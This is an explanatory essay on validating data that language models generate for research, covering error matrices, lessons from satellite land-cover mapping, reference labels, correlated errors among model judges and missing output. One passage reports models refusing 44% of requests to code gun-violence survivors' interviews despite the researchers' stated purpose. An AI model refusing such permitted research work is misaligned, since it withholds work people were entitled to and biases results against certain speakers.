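# How to validate data generated by language models before using them in empirical science

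## What generated data are, and what mapping from satellites learned about checking them

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly estimating which fragment is likely to come next. Researchers also use them for measurement, giving a model thousands or millions of documents and getting back a table. Generated data are the labels, coordinates or facts that a model produces from source material and that researchers then analyse as data. Validation, or accuracy assessment, means estimating how often generated data are wrong by comparing a sample of them with independent reference data, which are more accurate but may still contain errors.

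### Three kinds of generated data

The simplest kind of generated data is a class label. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, imagine a political scientist who wants to know whether exposure to protests reduces votes for a semi-autocratic government. The analysis needs a yes-or-no label for whether each article in a large news collection reports a protest. In their example, a language model labels every article for a total of ten dollars.

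Language models can also generate coordinates. Natural history museums and herbaria hold billions of specimen records, and many of the older ones describe the place of collection only in words. The record of one fungus from New Zealand reads "C. 10 km N of Lake Wanaka, 1 km N of Makarora" and adds that the spot is near Pipson Creek. To work out the latitude and longitude, a person has to find the lake and the town, measure both distances and use the creek to narrow down the location. This can take from five minutes to an hour and a half, depending on the method. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025), in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, trained a model to produce coordinates directly from such descriptions. On average across their datasets, 65% of its answers fell within 10 km of the recorded location.

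The third kind is a fact extracted from a text. *Wikimpacts 1.0* (Li, Thiery and colleagues, 2026) ran Wikipedia articles about storms, floods and other climate disasters through OpenAI's GPT-4o and recorded the deaths, injuries and damage that the model extracted. For the European floods of 2021, the database lists 243 deaths, including 196 in Germany and 23 in the Belgian town of Pepinster.

Datasets like these soon become too large for anyone to read all the sources. *Introducing Groundsource*, by Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen at Google (2026), describes 2.6 million flood records that the company's Gemini model extracted from news in 80 languages. By comparison, a disaster alert system run by the United Nations and the European Commission has about 10,000 entries. When reviewers checked Groundsource records by hand, 60% had the right place and time, and 82% were accurate enough to be useful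 in practice. Someone who downloads the table cannot tell which records are accurate.

### From source to result, and where errors enter

Most such projects follow the same steps. Researchers choose the source documents and write a codebook, the rules that define each class and settle doubtful items. They turn the codebook into a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each document. They run the model, parse its answers (convert the text into values), put the values in a table and do the downstream analysis, such as a count, comparison or regression.

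Errors can enter a dataset before the language model processes any text. Li and colleagues began with a keyword search of Wikipedia that returned 30,085 articles, including some about the Miami Hurricanes football team. A small trained classifier selected 4,900 as relevant. The team then checked the articles by hand, removed 184 irrelevant ones that the classifier had selected, and added 330 relevant ones that it had rejected, for a total of 5,046. Without that check, they would have missed about one in fifteen of the relevant articles. Their pipeline also skips tables, so a death toll that appears only in a table never reaches the database.

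Document length causes a similar loss. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) extracted 3,572 disaster records from 10,000 documents held by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. To keep costs down, it gave the model at most 12,000 characters of each document, but the median institutional report in the collection has about 30,000. The paper therefore treats "no event extracted" as "not assessed", not as evidence that no event occurred.

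The codebook is the next weak point. Human coders who receive a vague definition of "protest" will ask whether strikes count and how many people make a protest. Halterman and Keith warn that a language model can "fail silently" because it returns a plausible label for every article, even if the instructions contain only the word "protest". A model may also fail to follow a good codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tests whether models apply the codebook's rules or rely on the familiar meaning of a label in political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom.

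Choosing the prompt with the highest yield is also risky, because a prompt can raise its yield by catching more real events or by letting in more false ones. Andreozzi and colleagues tried five prompts on the same 400 documents and kept the one that found high-confidence events in the most documents, 58 compared with at most 44 for the others. They also made a comparison with human annotations, which is needed to tell whether a higher yield comes from real events or false ones.

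Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to set the randomness setting to zero, and caution that some variation between runs may remain. At zero, the model returns its most likely answer, which may not be correct. They also show how parsing can go wrong. A model that should return a score from 0 to 2 may write "two", or a whole sentence containing the number, and a program that looks for a digit can fail on either. Structured output, which forces answers into a prescribed format, largely removes this problem.

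However, a valid format is not evidence that an answer is true. In the disaster records of Andreozzi and colleagues, every hazard label came from the permitted list, but some locations had errors. A geocoder, a program that matches place names to objects on a map, had matched 4,435 mentions, and the team audited 75 of these at random. The match had the right place and extent in 58 cases, the right place but the wrong extent in 16, and the wrong place in one.

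Building the table involves further decisions that few users of the data will notice. Li and colleagues convert a phrase such as "more than 200 deaths" into a range from 201 to 301. Two documents about the same earthquake produce two records, so there can be more records than earthquakes. Any remaining errors carry over into the statistical analysis. Fang and colleagues point out that these errors can bias a regression even if the labels look highly accurate.

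### The error matrix

Suppose a researcher draws 100 news reports at random and has a language model label each one as protest or no protest. Trained readers then determine the right label for each report without seeing the model's labels. The error matrix, also called a confusion matrix, counts the reports for each combination of model label and reader label. The figures here are invented.

| | Reference label: protest | Reference label: no protest | Total |
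|---|---|---|---|
| Generated label: protest | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Generated label: no protest | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all items on which the labels agree, here (8 + 86) / 100, or 94%. Precision is the share of items given a label that belong to that class. The model labelled 12 reports as protest and was right about 8, so its precision for that class is 8 / 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of items in a class that were given its label, here 8 / 10, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of the population that belongs to a class. If the readers are right, 10% of the reports in the sample describe a protest, and because the sample is random, that figure also estimates the prevalence in the collection it came from.

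The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labeled every one of the same reports "no protest" would score 90% without finding any protests. When a class is rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects the easy negatives, so measuring how well a classifier identifies that class requires precision and recall.

The matrix also shows how errors affect a count. The model found 12 protest reports when there were 10, because it made 4 false alarms and only 2 misses. If it had made 4 misses, the count would have been exactly right even though 8 of the 100 labels were wrong. That might be good enough for someone who only wants the total, but a comparison between two cities would be wrong if the false alarms fell in one and the misses in the other.

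A more realistic project might have 100,000 news reports, of which a model labels 10,000 as describing a protest. The team can't assume that 10,000 is the true count, because some of those labels are wrong and the other 90,000 reports include an unknown number of protests. Each percentage point of error among those 90,000 amounts to 900 missed reports. Reading all 100,000 at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours and defeat the purpose of using a model, so the team has to estimate the errors from a sample.

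### The precedent

People who make maps from satellite images have been in this position for about half a century. A classification algorithm assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as forest, cropland or water. The resulting map may cover a continent, so nobody can visit all of it to check. Stehman and Foody, in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, call it "trivially easy" to make such a map with standard software. They add that a different algorithm, or different training examples, can produce a very different map of the same region. Nobody can tell which map is most accurate just by looking at them. Much the same is true of two columns of labels produced by two prompts.

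Some of the pioneers did check their work, and Stehman and Foody found error matrices for a crop classification from as early as 1970. But Congalton (2001), in *Accuracy assessment and validation of remotely sensed and other spatial information*, recalls that in the 1970s only "a few brave scientists and researchers" asked how good a satellite map was. The error matrix became a common tool in the 1980s, and Congalton's *A Review of Assessing the Accuracy of Classifications of Remotely Sensed Data* (1991) made it the basis of all analysis. By the 1990s most such maps had to meet some minimum standard of accuracy. Stehman and Foody searched the journal *Remote Sensing of Environment* for articles on both land cover and accuracy, and found six up to 1993 and 149 from 2014 to 2018.

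Users were slower to change. In 2006 the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work, published its first guidelines, *Global Land Cover Validation*. In them, Strahler, Boschetti and colleagues (2006) complained that many applications "simply ingested" global maps without regard to their accuracy. The usual excuses were that anything improved on the older sources, or that other uncertainties in the model were probably larger. People who use labels from a language model could make the same excuses.

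The 2006 guidelines did not cover how to estimate the total area of forest, which most users want to know. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013), a preprint of the guidance that came out in 2014, estimates the area from the reference labels of the sample. It recommends against relying on the number of forest pixels on the map multiplied by the area of one pixel, because the map's errors can bias that figure. Similarly, if a team reports 10,000 protest articles because its model labelled that many, the model's errors can bias the total.

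CEOS issued a new protocol, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, in September 2025 and revised it in November. In it, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) call a map without an accuracy assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis" and say nobody should use it as a source of information. They want at least 30% of a mapping project's budget set aside for the assessment. Fifty years of experience have produced a settled method, but they acknowledge that many global maps are still published without a rigorous assessment. They expect artificial intelligence to make this problem worse by making maps quicker to produce.

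### The parts of an assessment

The first of the method's three components is the sampling design, the procedure for choosing which items to check. The guidelines call for a probability sample, in which every item in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. Checking only the articles at the top of the file does not produce a probability sample, because the other articles have no chance of being chosen.

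The response design covers how labellers assign the reference label and how to decide whether the generated label agrees with it, including what information labellers use, what rules they follow and how they resolve disagreements. Tyukavina and colleagues require reference labels of higher quality than the map, which can come from better evidence, such as a sharper image or a site visit, or from a more careful reading of the same evidence, for example by a trained interpreter where an algorithm made the map. The labellers should not know the map's label for that location. For news reports, a more careful reading is usually the only option because the article is the only evidence.

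The analysis uses the comparison to estimate accuracy and the size of each class, with a margin of error. Map makers have other names for the measures defined above. They call precision "user's accuracy", because it concerns a person who relies on the label, and recall "producer's accuracy". The formulas have to fit the sampling design. If the team with 100,000 reports checks 50 that the model labelled as protest and 50 that it did not, half the reports in the error matrix will be labelled as protest, compared with a tenth of the collection, so percentages taken straight from the matrix will be misleading. Stehman and Foody give a similar example for maps, in which 3 to 5% of the land in a region has changed but half of the land in the error matrix has.

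### Where the analogy is weak

A pixel corresponds to a patch of ground, and what is there doesn't depend on what the map maker thinks. Many classes of text have no such independent reference. Halterman and Keith compared four codebooks that researchers use for protests. The one from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, sets no minimum and includes violent events. Two of the four codebooks count labour strikes as protests, while ACLED's expressly excludes them. A sentence such as "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" can therefore have different correct labels under the ACLED and Consortium codebooks.

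Mapping also has classes that depend on people, so the contrast is one of degree. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations defines forest by land use, so a clear-cut that foresters will replant still counts as forest, though it would not under a definition based on tree cover. Tyukavina and colleagues note that imagery alone is enough to determine tree cover, but determining the intended use of the land requires other information.

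Of the three kinds of generated data, coordinates fit the precedent best, since each specimen came from a specific place. A death toll fits only partly, because there is a true number of dead, but Li and colleagues set out to reproduce what Wikipedia reports without judging its reliability. When they looked at the article on the 2021 floods again in January 2026, its national figures added up to 239. The 243 in the database may accurately copy the earlier article and still be wrong about the floods.

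Of the kinds of generated data, class labels for text are the least like pixels in a satellite map, because nobody can check them by visiting a place. Someone who doubts that an article was correctly labeled as reporting a protest can only reread the article and the codebook. If the codebook doesn't say whether strikes count as protests, an article about a strike has no correct label until someone adds a rule.

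## Accuracy, repeatability and validity are different claims

A researcher who calls generated labels "reliable" may be claiming any of four things. Repeatability means that the model gives the same answer when run again on the same text. Agreement means that its answers match those of other coders, usually people. Accuracy means that its answers are correct according to the codebook. Construct validity means that its answers measure the concept the study is about, which the codebook may describe badly or incompletely.

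Suppose a team studying whether abuse drives women out of local politics uses a model to label online replies to councillors as offensive or not. The codebook counts a reply as offensive if it insults the councillor with a slur or a swear word. A model that flags every swear word will label "damn good speech" as offensive on every run, so its label is repeatable, but human coders will disagree with it. A better model may agree with the coders but share their mistakes, for example if neither recognises a new slur.

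Suppose the model and the coders get every label right. A reply that politely mentions which school the councillor's children attend is correctly labelled "not offensive", because it contains no slur or swear word. The study would therefore not count it, even though it might do more than any swear word to make her resign.

Poor repeatability limits accuracy. If two runs give different answers for 10% of yes-or-no items, one of them must be wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Accuracy can still be low when repeatability is high, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

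People and models can also make the same mistake. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes an experiment in which Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The model's ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with the human ratings, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both the model and the raters took negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

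*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) measured repeatability and construct validity on the same texts. In the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, 348 participants both submitted a text and answered survey questions. A model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. Agreement across five runs was above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. But the scores' correlations with the same participants' survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

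The wording accounts for part of the gap. The prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the participant was. Almost everyone who brings up safety in such a submission sounds concerned, so the text scores hardly separate the mildly worried from the very worried. The differences were also systematic, with business associations expressing more concern in their texts than in the survey, by about one standard deviation, and public authorities expressing less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth. The text scores could be the better measure for a study of what lobbyists say in public, but they are a poor substitute for survey answers about how worried people are.

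A more accurate model can't make up for an incomplete codebook. Halterman and Keith simulated data in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones sharply lowered it. One codebook excluded violent events, and the other didn't mention violence. Each of 250 runs used 10,000 model labels, 1,000 expert labels and a statistical correction for the model's errors. The estimates were right on average with the codebook that excluded violent events. With the other codebook, they were biased however accurate the model was, because the expert labels used for the correction didn't exclude violent events either.

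### What published studies check

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined how researchers support such claims. They collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight flagship social science journals, including the *American Political Science Review*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *PNAS* (psychology papers only). A keyword search narrowed these to 246, of which 27 had prompted a language model to assign a number or category to a social concept. Those 27 papers contained 50 such tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 tasks and simulated survey respondents in three. Its output was central to the paper's claims in 38 of the 50.

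In 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Rathje and colleagues, for example, asked "Is the following post offensive?" and told the model to answer 1 or 0. Seven tasks had a dictionary-style definition, and only four had a detailed one that said what to include and exclude.

Desai and colleagues think a missing definition does more harm with a model than with human coders, because nobody can trace the source of how a model applies "offensive". The definition mainly gives researchers something to validate against. They don't insist that it go into the prompt, because long definitions sometimes lower performance.

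The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, across six papers. Sultan and colleagues had a model label headlines for four concepts and validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind, usually a comparison with another measure of the same concept. That other measure came from people in 30 tasks and from other software in 16, with some tasks using both. In eight tasks the software was an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which counts words from preset lists, and for six of these nobody had checked that the tool worked on the material. Some of the human comparisons covered very little of the data, such as one that included 50 of 68,000 posts.

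These figures are based on what the papers reported, so some researchers may have done checks they didn't report. The set is small and covers the first wave of such work. But all 27 papers passed review at leading journals, and later authors are likely to copy them.

### Six kinds of evidence

Desai and colleagues divide the evidence for construct validity into six kinds and illustrate them with an imagined project in which a model reads open-ended survey answers and labels how safe people feel in their neighbourhood.

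| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | The share of "unsafe" labels is believable, and a quick read of some answers turns up nothing odd |
| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measure of the same concept? | Researchers label a representative sample themselves and get similar results, after allowing for chance |
| Discriminant | Do they pick up a related concept instead? | Answers that complain about the area but raise no safety concern do not get the label "unsafe" |
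| Content | Do they cover every part of the concept? | The labels catch worries about traffic as well as crime, if the definition includes both |
| Predictive | Do they go along with outside facts that they should be related to? | People on streets without working lamps get the label "unsafe" more often |
| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory expects? | Labels of "safe" are more common where neighbours trust each other |

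In one published study, human participants checked face validity by looking over 100 randomly chosen outputs. Marks and colleagues tested convergent validity by comparing a model's labels with their own. Hur and colleagues tested hypothesis validity by checking whether the sentiment of people's writing, as scored by a model, predicted their symptoms of depression three weeks later. But a team can't use the same correlation both to validate its labels and as its main finding.

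Bisbee and colleagues had a model simulate answers to a political survey and found that it exaggerated the hostility between parties. This is a failure of content validity, because the model overstated one part of public opinion. They also checked whether the model's answers fitted the explanations it gave for them, which Desai and colleagues count as predictive validity. This is weaker evidence than the street lamp example, because the answer and the explanation come from the same model. Di Leo and colleagues searched for their test data in a large web archive used to train models, which Desai and colleagues cite as an example of discriminant validity. If the model had memorised the data, a high score would be weak evidence that it measures the concept well.

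The consultation study includes a more direct test of discriminant validity. The model's score for concern about rights correlated at 0.18 with the survey question on rights and at 0.16 with the one on explainability. If the model had separated the two concepts, the first correlation would be clearly higher than the second. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suspect that the model picked up a general tone of concern.

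### Refusals and missing output

All of these checks compare labels, but models sometimes return none. A company's content filter may block a text, or the model may output a refusal. Desai and colleagues found an explanation of how researchers handled such cases for only 21 of the 50 tasks in their survey. Rathje and colleagues discarded the items that set off a filter. Le Mens and colleagues repeated the prompt until the model returned a number.

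Discarding items that the model refuses to label can bias the results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies to councillors are offensive, and the model refuses to label 80 of those and 20 of the others. That leaves 900 replies, 120 of them offensive. Even if the model labels all 900 correctly, the team will report that 13% of replies are offensive when the true figure is 20%. Comparisons between councillors will also be wrong if some receive more of the worst abuse than others.

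*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used models, including small versions of Meta's Llama, to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests. The most common reason they gave was that the accounts were too graphic, although the prompts explained that the requests came from researchers. African American English also triggered refusals, and one racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal even when the speaker did not use it as an insult. The analysis therefore left out much of what the survivors said about the violence, and it was more likely to leave out the words of people who spoke African American English.

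Refusals don't always harm the results. Le Mens and Gallego checked the texts their model declined to score and concluded that most had no clear political position to measure. Bisbee and colleagues checked too, and found that removing refusals left their results unchanged. Repeating the request until the model gives a number is riskier in one respect, because the finished table has no missing values to show users where the model refused. A team can avoid both problems by recording "no answer" as a separate outcome, counting it for each group in the analysis, and having people label some of those items.

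### When agreement with human coders is enough

Many researchers would say this asks too much. They would use a model's labels as they have always used human ones if the model agrees with careful human coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the best evidence for this view. They took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each concept. The three of them and thirteen language models then labelled the texts using the same codebooks.

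They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Like overall accuracy, agreement that isn't corrected for chance is misleadingly high when a class is rare. In one of the 14 studies, the human coders agreed on 90% of labels, but alpha was only 0.37.

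In the seven studies where the humans agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven studies, the humans' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that the humans had also disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that vague texts and codebooks cause much of the disagreement, and that a mismatch with a human label is not necessarily the model's error.

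The comparison somewhat favored the models because the three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Their claim also covers only how well a model applies a given codebook, not whether the codebook captures the concept.

For simple classes, that limit may not matter much. The human coders had an alpha of 0.87 on whether a text was negative campaigning and 0.75 on whether it was about taxes. A codebook's definition of "about taxes" differs little from what a researcher means by it, so high agreement on a proper sample is probably enough. Pita, who otherwise criticises relying on agreement, makes the same exception for labelling text as positive or negative in tone, because most of the evidence is in the words themselves. On emotive rhetoric, however, the human coders' alpha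 was −0.02, slightly worse than chance, so matching one of them would not show that a model labels it well.

A model may match the coders without using the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested this on two small models with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. In one test, they added a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and put a sentence about elephants into some documents. A model that follows the codebook should change its label only when both the rule and the elephant sentence are present. In another, they swapped the names of the categories but left the definitions in place. The models did poorly on both tests, which suggests that they relied on what a word like "riot" usually means. The score also rose when the codebook was cut from names and definitions to names alone.

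Those models are now far out of date, and stronger ones make better use of instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, several of them to between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small models got worse. The swapped names and the elephant are still an easy way to test whatever model a team plans to use.

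Pita proposes grain calibration, a test for concepts that come from a theory. The researcher splits the concept into yes-or-no questions that a model can answer from the text, and has the model quote the passage that supports each answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a label. If this method does much worse than giving the model the whole codebook, the model may be using something other than these questions and this rule when it labels from the codebook.

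*Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) tried this on AMALIA, a model that Portugal built with public money. The concept was "authority" in moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on. A text counts if it mentions an authority, such as a president, or the social order, and also takes a stance on obedience or judges a power-holder's fitness to rule. It also counts if it takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values.

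He scored both routes against human labels with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the protest labels in the error matrix above, F1 is 0.73. AMALIA scored 0.71 with the whole codebook and 0.36 with the separate questions. On the same 748 texts, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.75 with the codebook and 0.73 with the questions, so the texts and the rule can't be the main cause of the gap between AMALIA's two scores. Pita also examined 46 texts that AMALIA had labelled "authority", contrary to the human coders' unanimous view. A panel of language-model readers attributed 36 of these errors to surface cues, such as general moral outrage or the presence of a powerful person, though the readers initially agreed on only 63% of cases.

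The gap could also arise because AMALIA is bad at answering the separate questions. It found an authority or a reference to the social order in only 18% of the texts in the main test, although human annotators marked about half of the collection as expressing the concept. Missing so many mentions would by itself lower the second score, however well the model applies the whole codebook. A team that finds a large gap therefore still has to read the errors to learn whether the model is taking shortcuts or can't answer the questions. As Pita notes, a small gap shows only that the model can reach the label through the theory's questions, not that it does so when given the whole codebook at once.

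## Reference data: what the output is compared with

Any estimate of accuracy depends on someone deciding the right label for each checked item, and that person may be wrong. Some mapping specialists call these labels "ground truth". Tyukavina and colleagues write "reference data" instead, because people use "ground truth" both for what a surveyor saw on site and for what an interpreter saw in a sharper image. They also object to the word "truth", because even field surveys contain errors.

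Errors in reference data can be large. In one cited study, expert interpreters of satellite images disagreed on about 30% of cases. In another, agreement was 94% for water but only 46% for the class "disturbed".

Even small errors in the reference data can distort an assessment, as this example adapted from the geographer Giles Foody shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 news reports describe a protest. A model correctly labels 90% of the protest reports and 90% of the others, so its true recall is 90%. The coders who produce the reference data correctly label 95% of each group, and their errors are independent of the model's. They label 230 reports as protests, of which 190 are correct and 40 are wrong. The model has labelled 175 of those 230 as protests, so its recall appears to be 76%. The coders' count of protests is also 15% too high.

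Coding errors distort the counts of rare classes most. If only 5 of the 1,000 reports describe a protest and the coders are right 80% of the time, they will label about 203 of them as protests.

### What good reference data require

Reference labels must be better than the model's labels, because a standard assessment counts every mismatch as the model's error. For text, this usually requires trained coders who have practised with the codebook and have time to read the whole document. They may also need to know the subject. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of reporting questions for people who use language models as judges, cites a study in which annotators familiar with gang activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

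The accuracy of reference labels can matter more than their number. Tyukavina and colleagues report a comparison in which 100 labels that were 99% correct gave a better estimate of overall accuracy than 10,000 that were 95% correct. Suppose a model assigns yes-or-no labels and is right 90% of the time. Coders who are 95% accurate and err independently of the model will agree with it on only 86% of items, and a larger sample will not bring that figure closer to 90%. With the 100 better labels, the expected agreement is 89%, and chance typically moves the result by about three percentage points.

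The reference data should also be separate from the examples used to train the map. If an interpreter mistakes wet meadow for cropland in the training examples, the map will repeat the mistake, and checking it against reference labels from the same interpreter will not reveal the error. Researchers may not need to train a language model themselves, but the same problem arises with examples they put in the prompt or consult while revising it. A team can avoid this by settling the prompt before drawing the validation sample, and by having people who did not write the prompt label the sample. Tyukavina and colleagues give their highest rating for independence only when a separate organisation does the assessment.

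People who label reference data to check a map may lean towards the map's label in doubtful cases if they know it. To avoid this in a text project, two coders can each label the validation sample without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

The team can also use this double coding to measure the quality of the reference data. It reports how well the coders agreed, usually with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, and then settles the differences. In many mapping projects, the interpreters discuss each disagreement until they reach a consensus. Text projects can also have a more experienced coder, the adjudicator, decide. Doubtful items should stay in the sample, because removing them would make it easier to label than the collection it represents. If a coder has noted a second-choice label, the team should not count a model's answer as correct when it matches only that label.

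Finally, Tyukavina and colleagues want teams to publish the reference labels item by item, so that others can check them. If privacy or ownership prevents full release, a mapping team can publish the labels without the exact locations, and a text project could publish them without the documents. The protocol makes an exception for reference data meant to test several maps, because map producers could train on the labels. Public test sets for language models carry a similar risk, since developers may include them in training data.

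### Shared errors

Suppose a model and a human coder each label the same 100 articles as protest or no protest, and each labels 90 of them correctly. How often they agree depends on whether they make mistakes on the same articles.

| | Independent errors | Errors on the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 90 |
| Only the model right | 9 | 0 |
| Only the coder right | 9 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 10 |
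| Same label | 82 | 100 |

If a model and a human coder each label 90 of 100 articles correctly, their agreement depends on whether they make the same errors. If their errors are independent, the coder is right about 81 of the 90 articles that the model gets right, and wrong about one of the 10 that it gets wrong. With a yes-or-no label, two wrong labels must match, so the coder and the model agree on about 82 articles. If they err on the same articles, they agree on all 100. A team that treats the coder's labels as correct will therefore report an accuracy of about 82% in the first case and 100% in the second, although the model's true accuracy is 90% in both.

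The same arithmetic shows why double coding works. Two coders who are each right 90% of the time and err independently will disagree on 18 of 100 articles and make the same mistake on one. An adjudicator who resolves all 18 correctly leaves 99 correct labels. If the coders always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and all ten mistakes remain.

Shared errors can also make a less accurate model look better than a more accurate one. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation of maps with accuracies from 80% to 93%. Each map had its own reference dataset, and half of that dataset's errors were correlated with the map's. Every dataset made its own map look the most accurate, even the least accurate one. A team that drafts its reference labels with one company's model risks the same result when it compares that model with another company's.

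### Coders who see the model's answer first

Many projects have people review a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccines in New York, with five workers per excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama.

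Workers who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers used these labels as the reference, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions, so they had not simply stopped reading.

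Seeing a model's suggestions can also influence experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelling transcripts agreed with a model 43.9% of the time on average when they worked without help, and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

Some of that increase could be real improvement, because a suggestion can point to something a coder missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, the model identified an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the coders had overlooked. The coders still made their first judgement blind and saw the model's labels only afterwards. An expert later reviewed a set of items chosen for disagreement. Such a review can still miss mistakes that the coders and the model shared.

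Blinding can also fail without the team's knowledge. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers used language models to do their tasks. A team that hires such workers may be comparing its model's output with another model's output instead of human judgments.

### One language model checking another

Some teams deliberately compare the output with a second model's answers, because a second model is much cheaper than a human coder. But two models can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random.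 The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used single models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked them wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly.

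Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses in cases with a trusted answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

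effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges built from five smaller models, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number of judges was 3.5. For the three stronger models, the effective number was 1.4. Combining strong and weak models made the errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate on the same dataset, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. The correlations may differ for labelling documents, which is a different task from choosing between two responses.

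*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when models graded text against written criteria. Two kinds of model judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels and made many of the same confident errors. The paper could not determine why. The models may have read the criteria too literally or had similar training, but the human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions.

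A second model can still help find errors. Coders can start with the items to which two models give different yes-or-no labels, since one of the models must be wrong. The team also needs human labels for items on which the models agree, to find out how often both are wrong. Tyukavina and colleagues likewise advise against automated reference labels for maps.

### When no good reference exists

Sometimes coders disagree too much to provide a reference, or the only people who could label the data are too expensive. For such cases, Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, proposes a test that needs no human labels. It checks whether a model can rebuild a passage from its label. If "negative" describes a passage well, new passages the model writes to be negative should resemble it.

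The test has four steps:

1. The model labels the original passage.
2. The model writes 100 new passages of the same general kind and length to fit that label.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, scores how similar each new passage is to the original. The researcher averages the scores.
4. To learn what average to expect from a correct label, the researcher puts one of the model's own passages in place of the original and repeats the comparison many times. The label fails if the original's average falls in the lowest 5% of these results.

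The result counts only if the model recovers the intended label at least 90% of the time when it labels the passages it has written, and if passages written for different labels clearly differ.

Hansen tried the test on five passages about finance, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The model labelled a bank's warning about market conditions as negative and recovered that label from all 100 passages it had written itself. The original passage scored 0.623, just above the threshold of 0.620, so the label passed. The model also wrongly labelled this passage as discussing investments, and that label failed, with a score of 0.545 against a threshold of 0.590. But the test also rejected some sensible labels, such as one that marked a bank's earnings call as discussing technology.

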